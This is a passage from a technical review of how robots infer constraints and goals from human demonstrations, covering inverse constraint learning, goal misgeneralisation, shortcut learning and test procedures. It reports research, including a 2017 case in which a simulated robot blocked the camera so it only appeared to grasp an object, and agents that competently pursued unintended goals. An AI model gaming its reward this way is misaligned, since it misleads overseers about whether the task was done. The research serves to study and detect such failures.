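The first column of results favours KCL, because it measures whether the robot kept to limits that KCL had inferred. K-VIL and ReKep usually avoided hitting the obstacle and only passed closer to it than the demonstrator had. MBIRL's failure is more serious and supports keeping constraints separate from the reward. All four methods delivered the cup in every trial, so they would have scored equally on a test of task success.

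### What KCL assumes

KCL assumes depth images and recorded controls, which ordinary video lacks. It also assumes a demonstrator who behaves almost optimally and a family of possible limits chosen in advance.

The missing controls seem to be the smaller problem. Qiu and colleagues also used two recordings of people, one pouring from a mug and one putting a hammer on a shelf. They reconstructed the controls by treating each observed movement as a command. They then planned each task five times for a real arm, from new starting positions, and every plan stayed within the learned limits and reached its goals. This is promising, but five successes in five attempts for each task are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

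These recordings still included depth, which a developer with ordinary video would have to estimate. Errors in position cause errors of similar size in the learned limit. When Qiu and colleagues added random errors of about 1 cm to each coordinate in a simple driving task, the learned clearance was off by 1.5 cm. With 5 cm errors it was off by 7 cm, which could matter a lot near an open laptop.

Whether the person behaved near-optimally is harder to check. If the person needed only 30 cm of clearance but swung out to 49 cm out of habit, KCL would learn 49 cm as the required clearance. It would make the same kind of error if someone exaggerated the detour to teach a viewer.

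The choice of family matters because KCL can only find limits that somebody has included in it. For the pouring task, the researchers specified that the cup should stay roughly upright before and after pouring and close to the container in between. KCL found the thresholds and when one stage changed to the next. It can also choose among several proposed sequences of stages, but in a test on tying a knot, the correct sequence fitted only about 1% better than the two wrong ones. With noisier tracking, a wrong sequence might easily have fitted best.

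Distance and tilt can't express a rule about order, such as putting the lid on before carrying the cup. *ILCL* (2025) presents a method that learns such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. Robots using the learned rules broke the true ones 7.8% of the time on average across four benchmark environments, though the rate varied a lot between tasks.

### Learning without unsafe examples

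A learner trained only on safe behaviour has no examples of what to avoid. Earlier methods obtained such examples by letting a robot explore, or by adding recordings from policies that might have broken the constraint. Neither approach is attractive when breaking the constraint would cause damage, for example by spilling coffee into a keyboard.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate the unsafe examples with a model instead. They use the safe demonstrations to learn how actions change the state. Then they take a short stretch of a demonstration, alter the actions slightly and predict the result. If the altered version would have earned more reward than the original, they treat it as unsafe. The constraint is a neural network, so nobody has to choose a family of limits. Training also pushes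 the network to satisfy conditions like those in KCL.

This labelling is provably correct under ideal conditions. If the demonstrator's behaviour was the best the constraint allowed, anything better must break the constraint at some moment. The proof includes the best reward still obtainable after the short stretch ends, so a move can't look good only because its drawbacks come later.

In practice, the program has to estimate that future reward, and the estimate could be wrong in the places that matter. Suppose the cup goes straight for half a second and stops short of the laptop. It is now closer to the coaster, but it still has to get around the laptop. If the estimate doesn't account for that, the program will mark a harmless stretch of desk as unsafe. Also, the proof shows only that some moment in the altered version was unsafe, but training raises the average penalty over all of it,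 so safe moments may be penalized too.

The method nevertheless beat the alternatives in simulation. In four simple mazes, the predicted and true forbidden regions shared 71% of their combined area on average, compared with 43% for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from possibly unsafe recordings. Planners that used the predicted maps still broke the true constraint in 4% to 9% of steps. Some of these violations came from the planner cutting across corners, which it did in up to 6% of steps even with the true map. In more complex tests on five simulated robots, the method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE.

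In one of Zhang and colleagues' smaller tests, the accuracy of the estimate depended heavily on the quality of the demonstration. They told the program the form of the limit and left only one number to find. From a single demonstration, the program estimated a boundary at −3.0 as −2.98 for one robot. For another robot, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well, the estimate was −2.05.

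For human video, this removes the need to record unsafe behavior, but the main method still assumes a known reward and recorded actions, and it was tested only in simulation.

### The region of inevitable failure

Even a perfect learner with unlimited safe demonstrations may infer a different limit from the one the person had in mind. Suppose a person slides a cup towards the edge of a table and wants to keep it from going over. A fast-moving cup 1 cm from the edge will fall because nobody could stop it in time. A careful person never lets the cup get into either state, so their demonstrations can't show which of the two they were trying to avoid.

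Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved this formally in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They distinguish the *failure set*, the states in which something has already gone wrong, from the *region of inevitable failure*, the states from which a given body can no longer avoid failure. Control theorists call this region a backward reachable tube. It always contains the failure set, and it is larger for a body that is slow to stop or turn.

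Forbidding the whole region of inevitable failure has the same effect on a perfect demonstrator as forbidding only the failure set, because anyone who enters the region will end in failure. An ideal learner forbids the places that an unconstrained policy visits but the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the region at least occasionally, the learner forbids exactly the region of inevitable failure.

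The theorem assumes a perfect learner and a demonstrator who visits every safe state, which no real person does. Demonstrations of several tasks cover more of these states, but the learner may also forbid any that nobody visited.

Qadri and colleagues checked the result with a simulated vehicle that had to drive around a circular obstacle. They gave the learner demonstrations from an agile version and a sluggish one, for about 200 pairs of start and goal positions, and calculated each version's region of inevitable failure directly. The learned constraints resembled these regions, and the learned constraint was larger for the sluggish vehicle although the obstacle was the same. With an agile enough vehicle, the region nearly coincides with the obstacle, which may be why earlier experiments seemed to show that learners recover the obstacle itself.

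### A worked example with brakes

For the cup on the table, the region is easy to calculate. A body moving at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $a$ needs a stopping distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 1 m/s, a person who brakes at 4 m/s² needs $1/8=0.125$ m to stop, while a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m. An ideal learner watching the person would conclude that a cup moving at 1 m/s may come as close as 12.5 cm to the edge. If the robot treats this as its own limit and starts braking there, the cup will still be moving at $\sqrt{1-2\times1\times0.125}\approx0.87$ m/s when it reaches the edge.

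The limit learned from the person is therefore unsafe for the robot, at least when the robot treats it as a boundary and reacts only on reaching it. Safety filters often work roughly this way. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) trains a filter like Brunke and colleagues', but uses a learned constraint to label which states are safe. During training, one version of the method checks only whether the state one time step ahead would break the learned constraint.

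A one-step check is reasonable when the constraint came from the same kind of body, as it did in their tests. If a body is outside its own region of inevitable failure, it has some action that keeps it outside. But a robot with weaker brakes can be outside the person's region and have no action that keeps it out.

The danger disappears if the robot plans far enough ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes. It then treats the person's region as a place it must never enter, and calculates that at 1 m/s it has to start braking 0.5 m from the edge. Qadri and colleagues warn that such a robot may be too cautious, but in the braking example it isn't. The person could also have stopped from any state in which the robot can stop, so the person's region rules out nothing that the robot could have done safely.

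The transfer makes a robot too cautious if it can brake harder than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator brakes at 1 m/s², perhaps because they are carrying a heavy pot, the learned limit at a speed of 1 m/s is 0.5 m from the edge. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² would then start slowing down four times as far from the edge as it needs to.

These calculations assume that the learner recorded speed as well as position. If it recorded only position, it would infer from a person gently setting a cup down 2 cm from the edge that 2 cm is always safe, but even the person couldn't safely move the cup that close to the edge at 1 m/s. KCL's distance limits also depend only on position. They should transfer well when the task itself requires the clearance, such as keeping drips off a keyboard, and badly when the person kept their distance because they needed room to stop.

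Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a forbidden region from each of several bodies with different dynamics and keeping only the overlap. At 1 m/s, demonstrators who brake at 2 and 4 m/s² would give limits of 0.25 m and 0.125 m, so the overlap would be 0.125 m. The overlap gets closer to the true edge as the demonstrators become more agile. This leaves less room for stopping, so planning ahead becomes more important. The researchers had not tested this proposal.

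### Limits that belong to the demonstrator

A person's body or tools may also impose limits that the task doesn't. Someone who can't reach across the desk will walk around it with the cup. A robot with a longer arm could reach across, but it will go around too if it mistakes the detour for a requirement of the task.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied such demonstrators in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*. In their main example, a person steered a robot arm with a joystick that could move it along only one axis at a time. A policy that imitated the person took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, while a robot trained with the paper's method took 12 seconds.

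The method does not use the person's actions. It learns a form of temporal-distance reward, in which a state that a demonstrator reached $n$ steps before the end scores $\delta^n$, with $\delta$ a little below 1. When the robot later finds a new route in practice between two states whose predicted scores have low uncertainty, the states along the route get scores in between. If those two states are 50 and 10 steps from the goal, a state halfway along the new route counts as 30 steps away. The robot can therefore earn reward for a shortcut that no demonstrator took.

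This reward is dangerous because it contains no term for real limits on the route. In one test, simulated demonstrators could move only up, down, left and right, and they crossed a grid by following the top row and then the right-hand column. The robot could also move diagonally, and it learned to cut through the middle. This was correct because the middle was empty, but the robot could have learned the same shortcut from the same demonstrations if a laptop had been there.

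The grid also suggests how to tell the two kinds of limit apart. For someone who can't move diagonally, going through the middle takes just as many steps as going around the edge, so avoiding the middle is no evidence that it is forbidden. An observer who wrongly assumes the person could have moved diagonally will think they passed up a much shorter route. The observer therefore has to compare the chosen route only with routes the person could have taken.

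Constraint learning can include this information. Both Chou and colleagues' method and KCL take the demonstrator's known control limits as inputs. In KCL, a limit on speed or reach has its own multiplier, so it can explain why the person didn't do better without a rule about the laptop. Yang and Sibai note that if the demonstrator departs from the controller that the method assumes for some reason other than safety, the learned constraint forbids the states they skipped and is too strict.

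Inferring constraints from human video requires a model of each person's reach, strength and comfort, which the video doesn't supply. Filming people of different builds helps. If a tall person carries coffee straight across a stretch of desk that a short person walks around, that stretch is probably not forbidden. If both go around the laptop, limited reach is a less likely explanation.

When it is unclear whether a limit belongs to the task or the demonstrator, too much caution is again usually the less harmful mistake. This favours keeping any uncertain limits on the route until somebody has checked them, and relaxing limits on speed and style of movement more readily when they clearly come from using a joystick.

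### Limits that leave no trace

Some constraints have no effect on what a person does. People usually carry a cup upright because it is the most comfortable way to hold it. If the cup never tilts by more than 5 degrees and tilting it further would have saved no effort, the 30-degree limit was never active, so its multiplier in KCL is zero and KCL discards it. The limit can be learned from a demonstration only if the cup reaches 30 degrees and tilting it further would have saved effort.

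More footage of the same kind doesn't help determine how far the person would let a cup tilt. If the largest tilt in a thousand demonstrations is 5 degrees, the person could have been respecting a limit of 10 degrees, a limit of 60 degrees or no limit. The demonstrations rule out only limits stricter than 5 degrees, because the person would have broken those.

This matters more for a robot than it would for another person. A person can hold a cup level with no extra effort, but a robot's wrist may have a joint limit that makes it quicker to roll the cup onto its side on the way to the coaster. The embodiment gap can therefore make a constraint important for the robot even if it never affected the person. A robot that has learned only the active limits will take the quicker route and spill the coffee.

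Methods differ in what they do where the demonstrations provide no evidence. KCL drops the limit, which can leave the robot too free. Shah and colleagues' program sometimes marked unvisited cells as forbidden, as constraints learned from a single task tend to do. This can leave the robot unable to work. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes a more informative approach, which considers every constraint in the chosen family that is consistent with the demonstrations. A state is certainly safe if all of these constraints allow it, certainly unsafe if all of them forbid it, and undecided otherwise.

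After a thousand demonstrations in which people keep the cup level, tilts of up to 5 degrees would be certainly safe and larger tilts would be undecided. A robot could stay within the safe range when doing so barely hinders the task, and a developer could see that the videos don't show whether larger tilts are safe. That information would have to come from another source, such as a norm supplied by a language model or a new demonstration in which the person has a reason to tilt the cup.

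## Testing whether a robot learned the wrong goal

Suppose the coaster was at the right end of the desk in every training clip. Someone then moves it to the left end, and the robot puts the cup down on bare wood at the right. This failure has at least three possible causes, and each needs a different repair.

### Three failures that look alike

The reward may be wrong even if the robot maximises it successfully. For example, a reward that compares the robot's camera image with the last frames of the training clips could be high when a cup is at the right-hand end with no coaster under it.

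In a well-known early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, using a reward learned from people who chose the better of two short clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The missed microwave handle and the unfolded cloth that VIP rewarded were errors of the same kind.

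Alternatively, the reward may be right, but the policy may have learned a different goal. If the robot earns a point only when the cup rests on the coaster, and the coaster is always on the right in training, the robot earns as many points by learning "take the cup to the right" as by learning "take the cup to the coaster".

The robot may instead lack the skill. Perhaps it never learned to reach across the desk, so it let go of the cup when its arm stalled.

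More training helps a robot that lacks a skill, but can make matters worse if it has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans with a world model and a learned reward. If the reward is biased, improving the world model makes the system better at reaching the wrong goal. A wrong goal can also have two causes at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a developer may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly from it.

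A policy trained by imitation has no reward to inspect. The nearest equivalent of a wrong reward is demonstrations or labels that misrepresent the task, such as clips that all end before the person nudges the cup onto the coaster.

### Competent pursuit of an unintended goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their simple video games, the agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

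Their formal definition compares two kinds of explanation for a recorded path $\tau$. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward $R$. In the other, it is a device $d$ that follows a fixed rule with no goal. The agent has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward in the new situation and, on average,

$$\sum_R P(\tau\mid R)\,P(R) \;>\; \sum_d P(\tau\mid d)\,P(d).$$

Bayes' rule can then suggest which reward the agent is pursuing. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the robot in place of the person, and it has the same ambiguity. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit the agent's behaviour in the coin game, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first. But someone testing a robot, unlike someone watching a person, can rearrange the scene and rerun the same policy as often as they like.

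Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise, a robot that can't reach the left-hand end of the desk might count as having the wrong goal. They provisionally treat a system as capable of a task if a developer can tune it to do the task in little time compared with training it from scratch.

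In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it didn't know. During training it shared the space with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck usually does less harm, since an agent that does nothing scores about 0 or 1, while the follower's score was well below zero. A robot trained on human video could similarly learn to do whatever the person does, and then skilfully copy a careless person.

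### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but isn't what the task depends on. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, divide what the robot observes into a feature $u$ that should determine the action and a feature $v$ that shouldn't. A policy without shortcuts satisfies

$$P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u).$$

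Given the coaster's position $u$, the tablecloth's colour $v$ should make no difference to the action $a$. But if every clip with a blue cloth has the coaster on the right, the colour predicts the action as well as the coaster's position does. A network may then rely on the colour if a large patch of blue is easier to detect than a small cork disc.

Roboticists also use the term *causal confusion* when a policy treats something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action as the cause of that action. A standard example is a driving policy that receives the car's speed as an input and learns that a stopped car should stay stopped.

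A robot can learn a shortcut without learning the wrong goal. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. In every demonstration, six irrelevant cubes lay on the table with the same colours and positions. The robot completed 89% of transfers with those cubes present, but only 23% when the researchers removed them.

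The robot succeeded in 23% of trials, but it touched the red cube in 87% and lifted it in 54%. It usually reached the right object and then failed to complete the task, so this looks more like a loss of skill than a wrong goal involving the other cubes.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same kind of policy with more varied cubes and tested it on the empty table:

| Irrelevant cubes during training | Touched the red cube | Lifted it | Passed it over |
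|---|---|---|---|
| The same six every time | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Always six, with varied colours and positions | 75% | 59% | 34% |
| One to six, with varied colours and positions | 100% | 98% | 91% |

Each figure averages three training runs with 50 trials each. Varying the colours and positions helped only a little, but varying the number of irrelevant cubes helped much more, even though training always included at least one. This is probably because the test changed the number.

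A shortcut can also make a robot drop a precaution while it pursues the right goal. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it sideways or upwards depending on whether another book was stacked on top. In the demonstrations, the sideways pull often coincided with a white background. The trained robot often pulled sideways because the background was white, even when a book was stacked on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials, compared with 84% after the researchers removed the misleading demonstrations.

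### How pooling datasets creates shortcuts

Developers often combine recordings from many places, which can create a shortcut that none of the original datasets contained. Suppose one laboratory always uses a blue cloth and puts the coaster on the right, and another always uses a green cloth and puts the coaster on the left. The cloth's color can't predict anything within either laboratory's recordings because it never varies, but it perfectly predicts the coaster's position in the combined data.

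Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, calculate how strong this link will be. They assume two equally large datasets that share no values of $u$ or $v$, with no link between $u$ and $v$ inside either one. The strength of the link in the combined data, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one, is then

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of $u$ and of $v$ inside each dataset, measured in bits. In the example with the two cloths, nothing varies within a laboratory, so $C=0$ and the link is perfect. If each laboratory instead used four coaster positions and four cloths of its own, equally often, each would contribute 2 bits for positions and 2 bits for cloths. Then $C=8$ and the strength falls to $4/12\approx0.33$.

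Overlap between the datasets weakens the link further. Xing and colleagues' formula for this case treats any shared value as overlap, but the proportions also matter. Suppose both laboratories use both cloths and both positions, but the first uses blue 90% of the time and the right-hand position 90% of the time, while the second uses each 10% of the time. The cloth and the position are unrelated within each laboratory, but in the combined data the coaster is on the right in 82% of the clips with a blue cloth.

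They found both problems in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Its component datasets were much less varied than typical image collections and hardly overlapped visually. In simulation, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appeared in only one of the component datasets.

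They then tested the explanation in controlled simulations. They built pairs of datasets in which each range of camera angles went with its own set of object positions, then swapped the pairings for the test. All three kinds of policy they tried relied less on the shortcut when each dataset was more varied or the gap between the two was smaller, except that more varied object positions didn't help the policy that received no language instruction, perhaps because nothing indicated which object mattered. The policies stopped following the camera angle before they learned to do the task properly, so a developer who looked only at success rates would have missed the first sign of improvement.

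On a real arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0, an earlier model in the same family as π0.5, on two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. When the camera position didn't match the instruction, the robot succeeded 20% of the time, and people judging by eye scored its shortcut behaviour at 0.6. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both positions, success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0. The added demonstrations were enough to teach the policy that the camera's position doesn't determine the task, even though they didn't show either of the original objects from a new angle.

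Combining human video with robot data can create the same problem. If only the human clips show eggs being sorted by colour, every example of the sorting rule also shows a human hand, and a policy could learn that the rule applies when a hand is in view. Kareer and colleagues' robot sorted better than chance with no hand in view, so it hadn't learned only this. The shortcut might still partly explain why it applied the rule so unreliably.

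### When more data helps and when it doesn't

Even a very small amount of variety in training can help if it is the right kind. Langosco and colleagues' coin game generated a new level for every attempt, but the agent still ignored the coin. Placing the coin at a random spot in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

But a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a dataset that passes the test of identifiability, because the cases that rule out that goal may be too rare to affect training much. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. In training attempts lasting 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. The agent was rewarded for apples but never for shields, so its experience contained the information it needed to learn the right goal. In longer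 tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, whereas an agent trained on attempts of 100 steps did not.

More varied training data can also make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles in a simulated dataset from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, one policy's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero because the camera angle had become a better clue to the task. Tong and colleagues warn that adding too much synthetic video can weaken what a policy learns from the real demonstrations.

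An argument from November 2026 goes further, claiming that "no amount of data removes" one particular shortcut. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider a large policy that stays fixed while a small module learns to correct it. The large policy proposes an action $a_b$, a person takes over and performs $a_h$ instead, and the module learns to output the difference $a_h-a_b$. It seems natural to show the module the proposed action. But any such module $\Delta$ can be written as $f-a_b$, where $f$ is a complete policy, and its error is then

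$$\Delta-(a_h-a_b)=(f-a_b)-(a_h-a_b)=f-a_h.$$

Finding the best correction is therefore the same problem as imitating the person from scratch. Suppose the large policy proposes moving a plug 3 mm left and the person moves it 2 mm right, so the module should output a correction of 5 mm right. The module can get 3 of those 5 mm by reversing its input, which cancels the proposal, but it must still predict the other 2 mm, which is the person's whole movement. To fix this, Guo and colleagues withhold the proposed action from the module. With this design, success at inserting a real plug rose from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human correction.

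This is consistent with the evidence that variety helps. The tablecloth is linked to the coaster only because of how people collected the clips, so new clips can break the link. In the correction module, the link comes from the subtraction that defines the training target, so every new clip contains it too. The theorem also doesn't show that the harm is permanent. Imitating the person from scratch would work well with enough corrections, but a small module has only a handful of examples. For human video, the argument matters mainly when a developer calculates a training target from something the policy also receives as an input. It is worth checking for this before collecting more footage.

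### What maze agents prefer

A policy that has learned the wrong goal could behave erratically in new scenes, or its behaviour could follow a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in 298 agents that they trained to find objects in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one target, and others on one target and then another. The agents were not robots, and they learned by trial and error with a correct reward rather than from video.

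The researchers then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for every pair that can be made from 24 objects. This gave 276 test environments, with 100 attempts in each. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had pursued in training. They gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the system that ranks chess players:

$$P(\text{agent chooses } A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

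Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the object an agent chose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Scores could not predict the choices of an agent with erratic preferences this well. The result is striking because nothing in training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, though colour mattered more for an agent trained on a red diamond. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest why such findings don't generalise. After training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, they concluded that the preference for colour came from an arbitrary choice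 of colour channel. Retraining with a different random seed, which changes only the random choices made during training, could change the preference. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, so their evidence that shape matters more is weaker than their evidence that the preferences were consistent.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent had a stronger preference for that feature and a weaker one for the new feature.

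A simplified version of Brown and Young's mathematical model explains why. Suppose an object's value is the sum of a colour weight and a shape weight, and training raises both weights equally until the target is worth 10. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond weights of 5 each. The next target, a red cross, is already worth 5 because it is red, so training adds only 2.5 to each weight. The agent ends with red at 7.5 and cross at 2.5, whereas an agent trained only on the red cross would end with cross at 5.

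If robots behave similarly, this is a concern when training on human video first and robot data afterwards. Suppose the human clips teach a policy to move cups to the right end of the desk. If the coaster is also on the right in the robot data, the policy already does well on that data, so fine-tuning may teach it little about coasters.

### Robots that do the wrong task well

Some robot experiments count wrong goals directly. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested the policy OpenVLA in a simulated scene that allows ten tasks. Their program checked at every moment whether the robot had completed any of the ten, so they could label each attempt with what the robot had done.

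The researchers gave the robot prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". In 120 attempts, it did the forbidden task 95 times (79%) and completed nothing in the other 25. When the researchers asked it to do tasks, it completed 78% of them and completed nothing in the remaining attempts. Since it completed nothing about as often either way, the 25 attempts in which it appeared to obey were probably ordinary failures.

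Srivastava and Aqlan describe this as a robot version of goal misgeneralisation. It is less clear whether it meets Shah and colleagues' definition, because none of the ten fine-tuning instructions contained a prohibition, so the policy may never have learned how "not" should affect its actions. The distinction hardly matters to a user whose bowl ends up on the stove, but fine-tuning the policy on a few prohibitions would help to settle the question.

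The researchers also changed the instruction partway through 285 attempts. The robot completed the new task in 99 of them (35%), finished a wrong one in 23 (8%) and stalled in 163 (57%). The low success rate therefore doesn't show that the robot usually ignored the change and carried on with its old task.

Ordinary failure detectors work poorly here because the robot does the wrong task without difficulty. A detector based on the policy's uncertainty about its next action flagged only 21% of the attempts in which the robot did the forbidden task.

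Wrong goals also occur on physical robots. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, asked a two-armed robot to pack a stuffed yak, but it packed a bag of chips in 11 of 20 trials. They trained a second policy on demonstrations in which another person kept disturbing the scene while the operator carried on. This policy packed an item that the instruction hadn't named in 3 of 20 trials, and in none after further practice. The difference between 11 and 3 is unlikely to be luck. After further practice, the first policy knocked over or dropped some hand soap in 12 of 20 trials. In 6 of those 12 it then packed chewing gum, so a single attempt can include both a fumble and a wrong goal.

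All of these policies learned from robot recordings. For policies trained on human video, success rates are easier to find than counts of wrong goals. For example, *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) reports 43.3% success at pouring in one setting, with a 95% interval from 30.6% to 56.8%. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the robot spilled in the failed trials or poured neatly into the wrong container.

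Kareer and colleagues' count of reasoning failures comes closer to measuring wrong goals, but it combines cases where the robot pursued a wrong outcome with cases where it only did a step at the wrong time.

### A test procedure

For a robot that delivers cups to coasters, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. **List the cues that coincide with the goal.** Look through the training clips for anything that usually accompanies the coaster, such as its place on the desk, its colour, the objects beside it, the camera angle and the wording of the instruction. Include imperfect cues. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for a corner of its maze even after the reward had stopped being exactly there.
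2. **Build a scene for each cue in which it separates from the goal.** Put the coaster on the left and a cork-coloured notebook on the right, both within easy reach, and swap them in half of the trials so that a preference for one side doesn't look like a preference for an object.
3. **Include familiar scenes.** If the robot can't deliver the cup with everything in its usual place, the other scenes will reveal little about its goal.
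4. **Decide how to score each outcome before the robot moves.** Record whether it achieved the intended goal, achieved a rival goal or did neither. Also record what it touched first and whether it broke any limit on the way, such as passing over the laptop.
5. **Measure accidental successes.** Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. For the cup, remove the coaster and count how often the cup lands where the coaster would have been.
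6. **Repeat the test on several training runs.** Two runs with the same data can produce policies with different goals.

Recording what a robot touches first is especially useful when the robot is clumsy. The benchmark in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) measures whether the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, separately from whether the robot completes the task. This distinguishes a robot that reaches for the coaster and drops the cup from one that never goes near the coaster. The benchmark also separates following the instruction from following the original training task.

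Two further checks help to find the cause. If the robot has a learned reward, the evaluator can use it to score both the failed attempt and a recording of someone steering the robot to the correct result. The evaluator can also follow Shah and colleagues' test of capability by giving the policy a few demonstrations of the correct behaviour and seeing how fast it learns.

| What the robot does | Which result the reward scores higher | After a few demonstrations | Most likely cause |
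|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | The robot's result | No need to test | The reward is wrong |
| Follows the cue | The correct result | It learns quickly | The policy learned another goal |
| Follows the cue | The correct result | It still fails | Unclear, since a missing skill may hide the goal |
| Stalls or drops the cup | The correct result | It learns slowly | The robot lacks the skill |

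When the cue is an object, an easier test of skill is to remove the notebook and see whether the robot can reach the coaster. This doesn't work when the cue is a place, because a robot that has learned to go right may go right even if nothing is there.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the evaluator runs 20 trials and sees no wrong goals. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

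$$p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14.$$

At 95% confidence, the robot could still pursue a wrong goal in up to about 14% of such scenes. Getting this limit below 5% takes 59 trials without a wrong goal. The limit varies slightly with the method used. For a result of 0 in 18, the formula above gives 15%, while Srivastava and Aqlan give 18% using a two-sided interval.

Clumsiness makes the evidence weaker than it looks. If the robot drops the cup in 8 of the 20 trials before showing where it was going, only 12 trials give evidence about its goal, and the limit for those rises to 22%. A robot that never finishes anything can avoid recording a single wrong goal, which is another reason to report all three outcomes.

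The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the scenes the robot will meet. Twenty trials at one desk measure how the robot behaves at that desk, so one trial at each of 20 different desks would usually be more informative. When Srivastava and Aqlan changed instructions partway through, the robot followed the new one in anywhere from 0 to 24 of 24 trials, depending on which two tasks they paired. An evaluator who tested only one pair could have concluded that the robot always obeys or that it never does.

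The number of trials grows quickly with the number of possible cues. Testing every pair among ten objects takes 45 scenes. If a robot's preferences are as consistent as those of the maze agents, an evaluator could test some of the pairs, fit a score for each object and predict the robot's choices on the rest. The evaluator could easily check whether this works by leaving a quarter of the tested pairs out of the fit, as Brown and Young did. This method wouldn't help with a cue that nobody thought to list.

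## Supplying the information that video lacks

If a robot takes the cup to the right-hand end of the desk instead of to the coaster, the developer can record new clips with the coaster somewhere else. That works well when somebody knows what to vary and has the means to film it. Otherwise the missing information has to come from a change to the training, from the person, or from the robot's own attempts. These remedies differ mainly in how much the person has to do.

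### Making a misleading cue harder to use

*Task scrubbing* requires almost nothing extra, because it changes how a policy is trained without changing the recordings. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues developed it in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) for vision-language-action models that use a visual shortcut to decide which task to do instead of following the instruction.

In the main test, a simulated robot learned two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, so either the angle or the instruction was enough to identify the task. The researchers then swapped the angles to see whether the policy followed the angle or the instruction.

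Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that tries to guess the task from the policy's visual features. The total training error is

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+w\,L_{\text{task}},$$

where $L_{\text{action}}$ is the error in the robot's actions, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ sets the strength of the effect. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce $L_{\text{task}}$ but adjusts the visual part of the policy to increase it. The cue doesn't disappear, and a new classifier trained afterwards could still tell the tasks apart. But the features that reveal the task keep shifting during training while the instruction stays the same, so the policy learns to rely on the instruction.

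| Policy | Success with swapped cues | Followed the cue | Success with familiar cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5, simulated | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA-V1, real robot | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

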